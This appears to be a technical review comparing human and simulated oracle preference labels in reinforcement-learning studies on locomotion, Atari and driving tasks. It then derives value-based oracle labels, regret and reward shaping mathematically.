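Human labels worked clearly better than the oracle's on Ant, the four-legged robot. The researchers told contractors to prefer a robot standing upright, then one whose center was higher, and to consider speed only as a tiebreaker. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder and helped less. In effect, the researchers gave people a better description of the task than they gave the oracle. An oracle programmed with the same priorities might have done just as well.

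In Enduro, the instructions asked people only to favor passing cars and not being passed, but people also gave credit for getting closer to other cars. If the agent passes no cars in either of two clips but closes half the gap to the next car in one of them, the oracle label is a tie, while a person picks the clip with the progress. Christiano and colleagues' agent trained on human labels did better than their agent trained on the true reward.

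In Qbert, human labels did worse than oracle labels. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colors, and the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues think that short clips of the game may be confusing. A labeler had to notice which hops changed a cube's color in 1.7 seconds of play, while the oracle simply added up the points.

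Human labels also did worse than oracle labels in the follow-up study by Ibarz and colleagues, who estimated that their labelers made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. When they added mistakes to an oracle's labels at those rates, it made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore explain only part of the gap between human and oracle labels.

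### Fifty people per pair

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on three tasks, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to stand, walk or run. For each task, they trained one agent on a crowd's labels, one on the reward oracle's labels and one on the true reward.

Each agent trained for 500,000 steps and received 1,000 labeled pairs in ten rounds of 100, the last at step 190,000. In each round, the crowd judged 200 pairs, with 50 people per pair, and the majority answer became the label. If most people chose "cannot tell", the researchers dropped the pair. They then drew ten different random sets of 100 from the remaining pairs to see how much the choice of pairs mattered. In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

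The table shows each agent's return as a share of the return of the agent trained on the true reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Crowd, up to step 190,000 | Oracle, up to step 190,000 | Crowd, afterwards | Oracle, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

While labels were still coming in, agents trained on crowd labels did as well as those trained on oracle labels. After the last round, the oracle-trained agents did better on all three tasks, and much better on the standing task.

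Labeling ended at step 190,000. For the remaining 310,000 steps, each agent trained on a fixed reward model while its behavior moved further from that in the labeled clips. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the reward models trained on the crowd's labels generalized less well to behavior close to the target. Further rounds of human labeling, which the experiment did not include, might have narrowed the gap.

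#### The crowd's early lead

After the first round, agents trained on the crowd's labels did better than agents trained on the oracle's. The agents had explored without a goal until then, so the crowd and the oracle could judge exactly the same pairs on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on these labels for 20,000 steps. The agents scored 0.66 on standing, 0.87 on walking and 1.01 on running with the crowd's labels, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 with the oracle's. The scores for running are high probably because the agent trained on the true reward had barely begun to run either.

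Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's advantage over the oracle to its use of ties. Two clips of a robot flailing at random almost never have exactly the same return, so the oracle always picked a winner, while the crowd often called a tie. Lee and colleagues had found something similar on Quadruped, where a simulated labeler that marked near-equal pairs as ties was more useful than the perfect oracle.

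#### Why good behavior is hard to compare

Early in training, one clip may show the robot lying on the ground and the other halfway up, and anyone can tell them apart. Later, both clips show it standing. Suppose the robot can earn a reward of at most 1 per step, and two 50-step clips have returns of 48 and 46. The oracle picks the first every time. A person may call it a tie, or choose by something the reward doesn't measure, such as which pose looks more natural. The oracle therefore still provides information about small differences in reward when the agent needs it for its last improvements. Metcalf and colleagues likewise argue that people find it harder to guide the agent as it approaches the target.

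Metcalf and colleagues also found that agreement between people rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that the later comparisons were harder, because harder comparisons should have made people disagree more. In one place the researchers describe the comparisons as getting harder, and in another as getting easier.

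On the standing task, people agreed strongly on most pairs in the later rounds, yet over the whole of training their labels matched the oracle's less often than on the other two tasks. Since people agreed with one another, their differences from the oracle were probably not random mistakes. They may have shared an idea of good standing that differs from what the reward function rewards. If so, the crowd's agent may have scored 0.61 partly because it learned what the crowd wanted.

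The videos support the same conclusion. The agent that learned to walk from the crowd's labels had both feet off the ground at once, so its gait was technically a run.

#### Agreement and performance

In the first round, the crowd's majority label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. These figures overstate the conflict because the oracle called no ties in that round, so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch even though the crowd hadn't preferred the opposite clip. In the second round, agreement fell sharply for standing and running and less for walking. In the last two rounds, it fell again for walking and rose slightly for standing and running.

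Agreement with the oracle did not predict how similar the two agents' scores would be. Running had the lowest agreement in the first round and also the smallest difference in scores.

Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether consensus among the labelers makes for better training data. They trained agents on three selections of 100 first-round pairs:

| Task | Random selection | Highest agreement among labelers | Lowest agreement |
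|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Run | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

Training on the pairs with the least agreement produced the worst agents. But training on the pairs with the most agreement produced worse agents than a random selection did for standing and walking, and its small lead for running was within the variation between runs. Pairs that everyone agrees on may be mostly obvious ones, which give the reward model little information about pairs that are hard to judge. The test covered only one round, in which people agreed on very little, so filtering might work better later in training.

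### Robots that fall over

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, compared human and oracle labels while testing a new kind of reward model. Their model uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to compute each step's reward from everything that has happened so far in the clip, whereas the standard model scores each step on its own. It also learns how much weight to give each step. They compared it with the standard model and with a recurrent network, an older design that also takes earlier steps into account.

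The researchers themselves labeled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per dataset and trained agents on fixed recordings. The scores in the table are averages over eight runs. On the maze and locomotion tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On the arm tasks, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

| Reward model | Labels | Ant in a maze | Hopping and walking | Robot arm |
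|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Oracle | 26 | 80 | 77 |
| Standard | Human | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Recurrent | Oracle | 39 | 86 | 73 |
| Recurrent | Human | 24 | 71 | 69 |
| Transformer | Oracle | 50 | 80 | 78 |
| Transformer | Human | 49 | 84 | 75 |
| None (true reward) | None | 59 | 84 | 79 |

The standard and recurrent models did worse with human labels on all three groups of tasks. The transformer gained four points on hopping and walking and lost at most three elsewhere. On hopping and walking, the recurrent model ranked first with oracle labels but came 13 points behind the transformer with human labels. The transformer's average with oracle labels was low mainly because of one Hopper dataset, on which it scored 39 with a standard deviation of 29, so its rank with those labels is uncertain.

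The standard preference model and the oracle both add up the rewards of individual steps, but a person's label may depend on how the steps fit together. In one pair from the maze, the oracle's label favored an ant that was nearer the goal but had flipped onto its back, while the human labeler preferred the other ant. In a pair of walking clips, the oracle's label did not account for a fall. Kim and colleagues found high rates of disagreement between oracle and human labels on all their tasks and warn that tests with an oracle can be misleading.

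The instructions told labelers to mark down an ant that had fallen, even if it was closer to the goal, and a walker that was about to fall, even if it had gone further. The labelers had therefore agreed in advance to use a criterion that the reward function did not fully capture. Adding a penalty for flipping over to the true reward would have removed some of the disagreement between the human and oracle labels.

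*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* used the same human labels for several tasks but got a different result. Both its own method and the original method of Kim and colleagues performed about as well with the oracle's labels as with human ones. When the researchers replaced the learning algorithm in Kim and colleagues' method with CQL, the oracle's labels produced much worse agents than human labels did. The study left out the ant maze because of a serious bug in the simulation, which also casts doubt on the maze results in other studies.

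### A trained crowd

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected labels on a larger set of tasks from about 100 paid workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. The workers read rules for each task and studied five examples that the researchers had labeled and explained. The researchers also mixed in pairs with known answers and discarded labels from workers who got too many wrong. In a trial on a driving task with all these measures in place, workers agreed with the researchers on 98% of labels.

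The researchers then trained agents on fixed recordings with three learning algorithms, using either the crowd's labels or the oracle's, and with either a standard reward model or a transformer. These are the average scores on nine locomotion datasets, on the same scale from 0 to 100, from three runs each:

| Learning algorithm | True reward | Standard model, oracle | Standard model, crowd | Transformer, oracle | Transformer, crowd |
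|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 82 | 74 | 73 | 70 | 69 |
| CQL | 78 | 51 | 50 | 52 | 56 |
| TD3BC | 76 | 75 | 52 | 63 | 72 |

With IQL, the crowd's labels and the oracle's gave nearly the same results on average. With TD3BC, the crowd's labels did far worse than the oracle's when the reward model was standard, but clearly better when it was a transformer. Some single datasets also showed large differences that are not visible in the averages. On one set of Hopper recordings, agents trained with IQL scored 70 with the oracle's labels and 87 with the crowd's under the standard model, but 64 and 23 under the transformer. Kim and colleagues had reached 85 on the same recordings, also with IQL and a transformer but with their own labels. Someone who tested only one combination could have concluded that human labels were much better than the oracle's, or much worse.

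Yuan and colleagues compared crowd and oracle labels on five Atari games, with 2,000 labeled pairs per game, and the crowd's labels gave the higher average score in all five. The differences in Boxing, Enduro and Pong were well within the variation between runs. In Breakout, however, agents scored 33.5 with the crowd's labels and only 3 with the oracle's, and in Qbert they scored about 11,300 with the crowd's and 8,200 with the oracle's. Human labels had failed in Qbert in 2017, but the agent in that experiment had to learn the game from scratch, and its labelers had played for five minutes. Yuan and colleagues' agents learned from recordings of a moderately skilled player, and the labelers had played for at least ten minutes.

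The driving tasks used a reward with eight components, which the researchers had adjusted several times. On these tasks, they measured how often the car completed its route.

| Task | True reward | Oracle labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn at a junction | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Avoiding cars that cut in | 85% | 81% | 80% |

On the left turn, the agent trained on the crowd's labels had a higher success rate than even the agent trained on the true reward. In one example, the true-reward agent ran into a car waiting ahead of it, while the crowd's agent stopped and let the car go. The workers' instructions help to explain the higher success rate, because they ranked reaching the finish first, avoiding collisions second and speed third. The success rate measures the first of these, whereas the true reward combines it with distance, lane changes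 and time.

### Newer comparisons and reused labels

Studies of new methods now often include some human labels, but many of these labels come from the same few people. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reuses two collections, one of them Kim and colleagues'. The collections contain 500 pairs for two of the locomotion datasets and only 100 for each of the others, all labeled by experts with set criteria. Good results from several methods on these labels are weaker evidence than they would be if each study had asked new people.

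Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used oracle labels for the main simulated experiments in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, although their method needs as few as ten labeled pairs. A person could label that many in under a minute at the pace of the 2017 contractors. The method extends those labels to thousands of other pairs that look similar on video.

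A high score with human labels may come more from the learning method than from the labels. In one task in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, a robotic hand turns a pen to match a target. Agents trained on human labels with the paper's own method scored 76 and 75 on two datasets, while agents trained on the true reward with IQL scored 54 and 51. But agents trained on human labels with IQL scored only 53 and 43. The paper suggests that methods like IQL, which estimate values, perform poorly with a hand that has 24 separate controls.

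Zhou and Biyik also tried Yuan and colleagues' crowd labels. They suspect these labels combine several preferences, which would be hard to capture with methods designed for a single labeler.

### What the researchers asked people to do

The labeling procedures differ so much that "human labels" means something different in each study.

| Study | Who labeled | What an unsure person could do | Runs per result |
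|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors, and one researcher on two tasks | Call a tie, or say "can't tell" and have the pair dropped | 1 |
| Kim and colleagues | The researchers | Call a tie | 8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | About 100 workers, trained and screened | Call a tie | 3 |
| Metcalf and colleagues | 50 members of a crowd per pair | Call a tie, or say "cannot tell"; the majority decides | 10 |

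Giving labelers a "can't tell" option changes what the reward model learns. If they can only mark a pair they don't understand as a tie, the data records the two clips as equally good. Dropping such pairs avoids this error but makes the human data easier than the oracle's, because the oracle labels every pair. To keep their first-round comparison fair, Metcalf and colleagues removed the same 27 pairs from both sets.

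Clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one to two seconds, and those in Kim and colleagues' study lasted three seconds. A longer clip is more likely to show that a robot is about to fall, so a person has more chance to disagree with an oracle that only adds up rewards.

How often people agree with the oracle depends partly on how closely their instructions follow the reward function, and this may be the most important factor. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation, which asks people to imitate a reward oracle. Their rules for Walker put movement to the right first and the height of the robot's center second. Both Kim and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues instead told people to mark down an unsteady walker even if it had gone further. This evidence does not show what people would prefer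 without instructions.

### Scoring people by the oracle's reward

Apart from the success rates, nearly all these scores come from the true reward, which favors the oracle because it used the same reward to label the clips. If people prefer a robot that walks steadily but the reward mostly measures speed, an agent that learns exactly what they want will score badly, and human labeling will appear to have failed. Kim and colleagues defend scoring this way by saying that their labelers were experts who knew the tasks. Yuan and colleagues list it as a limitation, since real applications may have no true reward to score against.

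*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists three ways realistic human labelers differ from its oracle: they give less direct feedback, can label less of the data, and produce noisier labels. These differences would remain even if people and the oracle used the same criteria for good behavior. In the cases of the flipped ant, the left turn and perhaps the standing robot, the criteria also differ, and a score based on the true reward counts that difference as human error.

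Kim and colleagues also compared agents without using the true reward. They watched pairs of runs from anonymous agents, chose the better run in each pair, and preferred agents trained with the transformer to those trained with the other reward models. But they had also labeled the clips themselves, and all the agents had learned from human labels. In a fairer comparison, new people would choose between agents trained on human labels and agents trained on oracle labels.

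Even when measured by the true reward, agents trained on human labels usually do only slightly worse than agents trained on oracle labels. Human labels work better when the reward is too sparse to distinguish most clips, as in Enduro, or when the labelers' instructions describe the task better than the reward does, as on Ant. They work worse when clips are hard to interpret, as in Qbert, or when the agent is already good and the remaining differences in reward are too small to see. An oracle is therefore a reasonable substitute for human labelers when testing whether a method can learn a task at all, but it is less reliable for choosing between two reward models or predicting how good the finished agent will be.

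## Labels computed from an expert's value function

The value oracle can rank many segments that the reward oracle scores as ties, because a value function includes the reward still to come. Metz and colleagues explored this oracle but used the true reward for their main results.

### The optimality gap

Take a segment of $H$ steps that starts in state $s_0$, ends in state $s_H$ and earns the rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{H-1}$. If $V_e$ is the expert's value function, the optimality gap is

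$$\Delta(\sigma) = V_e(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V_e(s_H)\Big).$$

The first term is the expert's expected return from the start of the segment. The bracketed term is the reward the agent collected plus the return the expert would expect if it took over at the end. The difference is therefore the return lost by letting the agent act for $H$ steps instead of the expert, and the value oracle prefers the segment with the smaller difference.

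The table works this out for two tasks in a long corridor, with a perfect expert.

| Task | Distance to the goal | Value at start | Rewards collected | Discounted value at end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step costs 1, no discounting | From 4 to 2 | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Each step costs 1, no discounting | From 4 to 6 | −4 | −2 | −6 | 4 |
| Reward of 1 at the goal, $\gamma = 0.9$ | From 5 to 2 | 0.656 | 0 | 0.656 | 0 |
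| Reward of 1 at the goal, $\gamma = 0.9$ | From 5 to 8 | 0.656 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.307 |

In the first task, the reward oracle again gives a tie. The gap of 4 is the two steps away from the goal plus the two needed to get back.

In the second task, the expert gets the reward on the step that enters the goal. At a distance of 5, this reward is worth $0.9^4 = 0.656$. Moving three steps away from the goal increases the distance to 8, where the value is $0.9^7 = 0.478$, or 0.349 after three steps of discounting. Both segments have a return of 0, but moving away adds six steps to the trip and reduces the discounted reward the agent can expect by nearly half. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a goal of this kind to argue against judging segments by their returns.

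The scale of the gaps matters if the oracle samples its choices from the Bradley–Terry model. With $\beta = 1$, it would pick the better segment 98% of the time in the first task but only 58% in the second.

### Regret and the values that cancel

The gap is a version of regret, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed as a model of how people compare segments. Write $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the values under the best possible policy. In a task where every action has a certain outcome, they define the regret of one step as

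$$V^*(s_t) - \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big],$$

which is the value the agent had before the step, minus the reward it received and the value it has left. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. For two steps,

$$\big[V^*(s_0) - r_0 - V^*(s_1)\big] + \big[V^*(s_1) - r_1 - V^*(s_2)\big] = V^*(s_0) - \big(r_0 + r_1 + V^*(s_2)\big).$$

The value of the middle state appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. In a longer segment, every value except the first and last cancels the same way. The middle values still cancel with discounting, because the regret of step $t$ is weighted by $\gamma^t$ and the next state's value gets an extra factor of $\gamma$.

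Both ways of counting give the same result for the agent that walks from cell 4 to cell 6. Its first step has a regret of $-4 - (-1 - 5) = 2$, and its second step also has a regret of 2. These add up to 4, which is the gap in the table.

The optimality gap uses a trained expert's value estimates in place of $V^*$. If those estimates equal the optimal values and outcomes are deterministic, the gap is never negative and is zero only when every action in the segment was optimal.

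### The end state in Lemma B.1

Metz and colleagues state as a lemma that the gap equals the expected regret of a segment if the expert is optimal and the task has a fixed length. The result holds for regret as Knox and colleagues define it, but the proof starts from a different definition:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a^*_t) - r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $a^*_t$ is the optimal action. This compares the immediate rewards of good and bad actions. In the first corridor task every action earns −1, so the sum is 0 even for the agent that walks from cell 4 to cell 6. The gap of that segment is 4, so the two quantities can't be equal.

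The proof subtracts the wrong value for the rewards after the segment ends. It extends the sum of optimal rewards to the end of the task, which gives $V^*(s_0)$, and should then subtract the rewards that the optimal policy would earn after the segment's last step. The optimal policy would be in cell 2 by then, where the value is −2. The proof instead subtracts $V^*(s_H)$, the value of the state where the segment ended. The segment ended in cell 6, where the value is −6, and the difference between the two values is the missing 4.

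The last line of the proof is therefore the right formula for the gap, apart from an error in the indices, but it does not follow from the first line. Starting from the sum of $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ fixes the proof. The corrected proof also covers discounted tasks that never end, which Metz and colleagues exclude because of infinite sums. The canceling only requires that the values be finite.

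### The gap as a shaped return

Reversing the sign of the gap and writing it out step by step gives

$$-\Delta(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big[r_t + \gamma V_e(s_{t+1}) - V_e(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V_e(s_H) - V_e(s_0).$$

So the value oracle also ranks segments by a sum of rewards. Each reward in the sum is the true reward plus the change in the expert's value from one state to the next.

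Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide a learner, and it can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for cycling toward a goal but did not penalize it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified additions that avoid this. They add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$, called a potential, can be any function of the state. The optimal policies stay the same. Over a whole run the middle potentials cancel, just as the values did above, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's policy doesn't affect where it starts, so the addition changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount.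 Without knowing more about the task, only these additions and rescaling the reward are guaranteed not to make a suboptimal policy look best.

The expert's value function is the potential in the formula for the negative gap. In the corridor, an agent that steps from cell 4 to cell 5 and back receives shaped rewards of −2 and 0. These sum to −2, the total true reward for the two steps, so the agent gains nothing by moving back and forth.

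Klassen gives two further conditions for tasks without discounting. Every policy must eventually reach the end of the task, and the potential must be zero once the task is over. An expert's value function should meet the second condition, because no reward remains at that point. The corridor violates the first, since an agent could stand still forever, but it would receive a reward of -1 per move with or without the shaping.

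The theorem holds even when the expert is poor. If the coin-tossing policy is the expert in the corridor, the shaped rewards are that policy's advantages, +1, −1 and −3, and the best policy is still to walk to the goal. But an optimal expert makes learning easier. With $V^*$ as the potential, the optimal value of every state is zero, so an agent can find the best action from the immediate reward alone.

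This guarantee applies to the reward behind the labels, but the labels depend on $V_e$, so two experts may rank the same pair of segments differently. The optimal policy is preserved only if the learner recovers the shaped reward well enough. The learner should also discount the rewards within each segment as the oracle did, whereas the usual reward model sums them without discounting.

The same sum is standard in training agents. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) uses it to estimate the advantage of the first action in a segment, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives it for segments that stop before the task ends. In training, the value function is that of the policy that produced the segment. The value oracle instead applies an expert's value function to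 another agent's behavior, so it measures every action against the expert's standard.

### When the two oracles agree

If both oracles discount in the same way, their scores for a segment differ only by $\gamma^H V_e(s_H) - V_e(s_0)$. They rank two segments identically whenever this term is the same for both, for example when the segments share the same start and end states. Knox and colleagues mention a related case in which outcomes are certain and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

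The oracles also agree when all states have about the same value. Metz and colleagues found this in MuJoCo, the simulator behind the standard walking and running tasks, where their experts' value estimates barely differed between the start and the end of a segment. They report that the negative gap and the discounted return then nearly coincide. Strictly, they differ by a constant, which doesn't affect comparisons. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step, $\gamma = 0.99$ and every state has a value of 100. A 50-step segment has a discounted return of 39.5 and a discounted end value of 60.5, so its gap is $100 - 39.5 - 60.5 = 0$. A segment of the same length with a discounted return of 35 has a gap of 4.5.

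The exception is a robot that is about to fall. If the value at the end of the first segment is close to zero, the gap rises from 0 to about 60, although the return is still 39.5. The value oracle can therefore penalize an unsteady robot, as human labelers did.

The oracles' labels differ most when the reward hardly varies until the task ends. Knox and colleagues give chess, Go, soccer and tasks where the agent must reach a goal quickly as examples. Metz and colleagues expect the gap to be a stronger signal than the return in games with rare rewards, such as Atari games.

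The value at the start matters too. Knox and colleagues compare a car that is speeding toward a brick wall with one that escapes a likely crash and only scrapes the wall. Suppose a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 5:

| Car | Value at start | Return | Value at end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall, crash now unavoidable | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape, the best possible outcome | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

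The reward oracle prefers the first car, as it did with the truck, because it only adds up rewards and can't distinguish a bad starting position from bad driving. The value oracle prefers the second car and doesn't penalize it for the scrape, which was already unavoidable when the segment began.

### Labels from Q and V alone

The gap formula still uses the true rewards in the segment, but an oracle can avoid them by summing the expert's advantages, $Q_e(s_t, a_t) - V_e(s_t)$. Hejna and colleagues did this on six robot-arm tasks. They recorded agents that succeeded about half the time, cut the recordings into segments of 64 steps, and estimated each segment's regret from the Q function and policy of an expert that always succeeded.

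If $Q_e$ and $V_e$ are exact and belong to the same policy, $Q_e(s,a)$ is the expected value of $r + \gamma V_e(s')$. The advantage is then the expected shaped reward, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues still applies. If the two functions are estimated separately, they may not satisfy this relation. An error in $V_e$ alone only changes the potential in the gap formula, but an error in $Q_e$ acts like an additional reward for a particular action, so it can change which policy is best.

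A mistaken belief about how the environment works has the same effect. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wrongly thinks a robot leaving a grid on the left will reappear on the right, near a treasure. A similar mistake in the corridor shows how much the choice of formula matters. Suppose the corridor ends in a wall behind cell 6, but the expert's values are computed as if a step into the wall led straight to the goal.

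- *Labels from Q and V:* In cell 6, the expert expects to pay 1 and be done, so a step into the wall has an advantage of 0. A step toward the goal has an advantage of −2. An agent trained on these numbers pushes against the wall forever.
- *Labels from the gap:* The agent actually pays 1 and stays in cell 6, so the gap is $-1 - (-1 - 1) = 1$. Every push costs 1, as it does under the true reward, and the best policy is still to walk to the goal.

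The gap avoids the mistake because it uses the state that the agent actually reached. Labels from Q and V require the expert to understand the environment correctly.

Marklund and Van Roy prefer a third score, the bootstrapped return, which adds the value of the end state to the segment return and ignores the value of the start state. The learner fits a reward function and a value function together, then discards the value function. They prove that the fitted reward ranks complete futures as the person would, even if the person's beliefs are wrong. Their proof assumes that some reward function describes the person's goals and that the person compares segments by imagining how each would continue.

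However, leaving out the start value changes what the labels measure. An agent that walks from cell 8 to cell 6 and one that walks from cell 4 to cell 6 both get a bootstrapped return of −8. The first has a gap of 0 and the second has a gap of 4, because only the first walked the right way.

### Lucky outcomes

When chance affects the outcome, the result of a decision can be a poor guide to its quality. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, but a segment that ends with the winning ticket has a high return. It also has a small gap, because the gap formula uses the prize the agent actually won.

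Knox and colleagues therefore separate the decision from the luck. They add to the regret of each step the amount by which the outcome beat its expectation, $[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})] - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$. The observed outcome then drops out, and the expected regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big],$$

which is the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed. The gap of a perfect expert is the realized regret, which includes the luck. The two are equal on average over many repetitions of the same actions.

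In one of their examples, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins a prize or loses 10, each with probability 1/2. The gamble is better than the safe action if the prize is 11, since it is then worth 0.5 on average, but worse if the prize is 9, since its average is then −0.5.

| Segment | Gap, prize of 11 | Expected regret, prize of 11 | Gap, prize of 9 | Expected regret, prize of 9 |
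|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles and wins | −10.5 | 0 | −9 | 0.5 |
| Plays safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gambles and loses | 10.5 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |

The gap and the return both rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last for both prizes. Only expected regret changes its ranking when the better decision changes. It gives a winning gamble and a losing one the same score because the agent made the same decision in both.

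The version of regret that suits a simulated labeler depends on whether the people it replaces judge decisions or outcomes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either, and that their training and the labeling interface influence which one they judge. Expected regret also requires action values from the expert, which brings back the risk of mistaken beliefs. Metz and colleagues cited chance as one reason for using the term "optimality gap" instead of "regret".

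### Segments better than the expert

With an imperfect expert, a gap can be negative even without luck. The coin-tossing policy has a value of −8 in cell 4 and −4 in cell 2, so an agent that walks directly from cell 4 to cell 2 has a gap of $-8 - (-2 - 4) = -2$, which means it did two steps better than this expert does on average.

Metz and colleagues prefer this to a simpler idea they considered, which was to penalize an agent whenever its action differed from the expert's. That would penalize any other way of solving the task, including a better one, whereas ratings based on the gap can give a superior strategy the top rating. None of the experts in their experiments was known to be optimal, so an agent could in practice find a better strategy than the expert's.

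The gap may credit a better strategy too late, though. Suppose the expert doesn't know about a door in cell 5 that leads to the goal in one step. The best route from cell 4 is to step back to cell 5 and go through the door, for a return of −2 instead of −4.

| Segment | Return | Expert's value at the end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 to cell 5 | −1 | −5 | 2 |
| Cell 5 through the door to the goal | −1 | 0 | −4 |
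| Cell 4 through the door to the goal | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The value oracle gives a lower score to a segment that ends in front of the door, because the expert's value function is lower at cell 5 than at cell 4. It ranks a segment that goes through the door above anything the expert would do. A learner that recovers all the shaped rewards will still go through the door, since −2 followed by +4 is better than the 0 for the expert's route. But if none of the labeled segments go through the door, the learner has only the labels that discourage the step into cell 5.

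A negative gap can also come from an expert that overestimates the end state or underestimates the start, so it isn't proof of skill.

### What unlimited labels can reveal

Knox and colleagues asked whether a learner with unlimited labels could find the optimal policies. They assumed that the data contain every possible pair of segments of some fixed length infinitely often, and that the learner fits the same preference model that generated the labels. They call a preference model identifiable if every reward function that fits such data perfectly has the same optimal policies as the true reward function.

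Their first theorem states that regret is identifiable if the labeler picks the segment with less regret more than half the time and is indifferent between segments with equal regret. This covers both noisy and error-free labelers. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. Segments made up of optimal actions therefore tie for first place in the ranking, and the actions in them are all the optimal actions for every state.

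The second theorem states that error-free labels based on returns are not always identifiable. The gamble above is one proof, because labels from the reward oracle are the same whether the prize is 11 or 9, so we can't tell from them whether gambling is wise. Realized regret has the same limitation, and therefore so do error-free labels from the gap.

Another proof uses a task with no randomness. An agent can leave the task directly for a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour. If each step of the detour gives −4, the detour is better, with a total of −8. If each gives −6, the total is −12 and the direct exit is better. An oracle that compares the rewards of single steps gives the same labels in both cases, because the direct exit loses to every other step and the other steps tie. Longer segments would distinguish these two cases, but Knox and colleagues show that lengthening the detour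 produces a similar example for any fixed segment length. Labels based on regret differ between the two cases even with single steps, because the direct exit has a regret of 2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

These two counterexamples depend on labels without errors. If the labeler chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, the share of answers for each side shows how large a difference is, and a cost of 4 no longer looks like a cost of 6. Random choice does not help in two further cases:

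- *Tasks that can end at different times.* Labels based on returns can't reveal the constant from the corridor. If the constant changes which actions are optimal, it also changes the order of segments by regret, so regret labels can reveal the change.
- *Segments of a single step.* Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step for a reward of 2. It should take the 1 if $\gamma = 0.4$ and wait if $\gamma = 0.9$. Returns of single steps don't involve $\gamma$, so the labels can't reveal it. The regret of waiting does depend on it.

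The theorem's case for regret is weaker in practice, because no dataset contains every pair of segments and an expert's value estimates are not the optimal values. The learner also has to compute each segment's regret under every reward function it considers, which means finding the optimal policy again each time the reward model changes. Knox and colleagues avoided the full computation with an approximation that they tested in small grid worlds.

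### Treating regret labels as returns

Most learners skip this computation and fit the usual reward model, whatever the source of the labels. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens if the labels reflect regret. The usual model assigns each step a number so that the sums over steps explain the preferences. For regret labels, these numbers are the optimal advantages, so the "reward" the model learns is an estimate of the optimal advantage.

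Mistaking an estimate of the optimal advantage for a reward would be harmless if the estimate were exact, because using the optimal advantage as a reward has the same effect as shaping the true reward with $V^*$. In 100 small tasks, agents trained on advantages learned from 100,000 comparisons improved faster than agents trained on the true reward.

The unknown constant becomes a problem again when the learner treats the labels as returns. If the constant is too high, the agent may never finish the task, and if it is too low, the agent may end the task too early.

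Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that used the learned advantages as rewards with one that picked the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, a choice that doesn't change if a constant is added to every advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which agent would do better by checking whether the agent could earn a positive total reward by returning to a state it had already visited, and whether the best policy ends the task.

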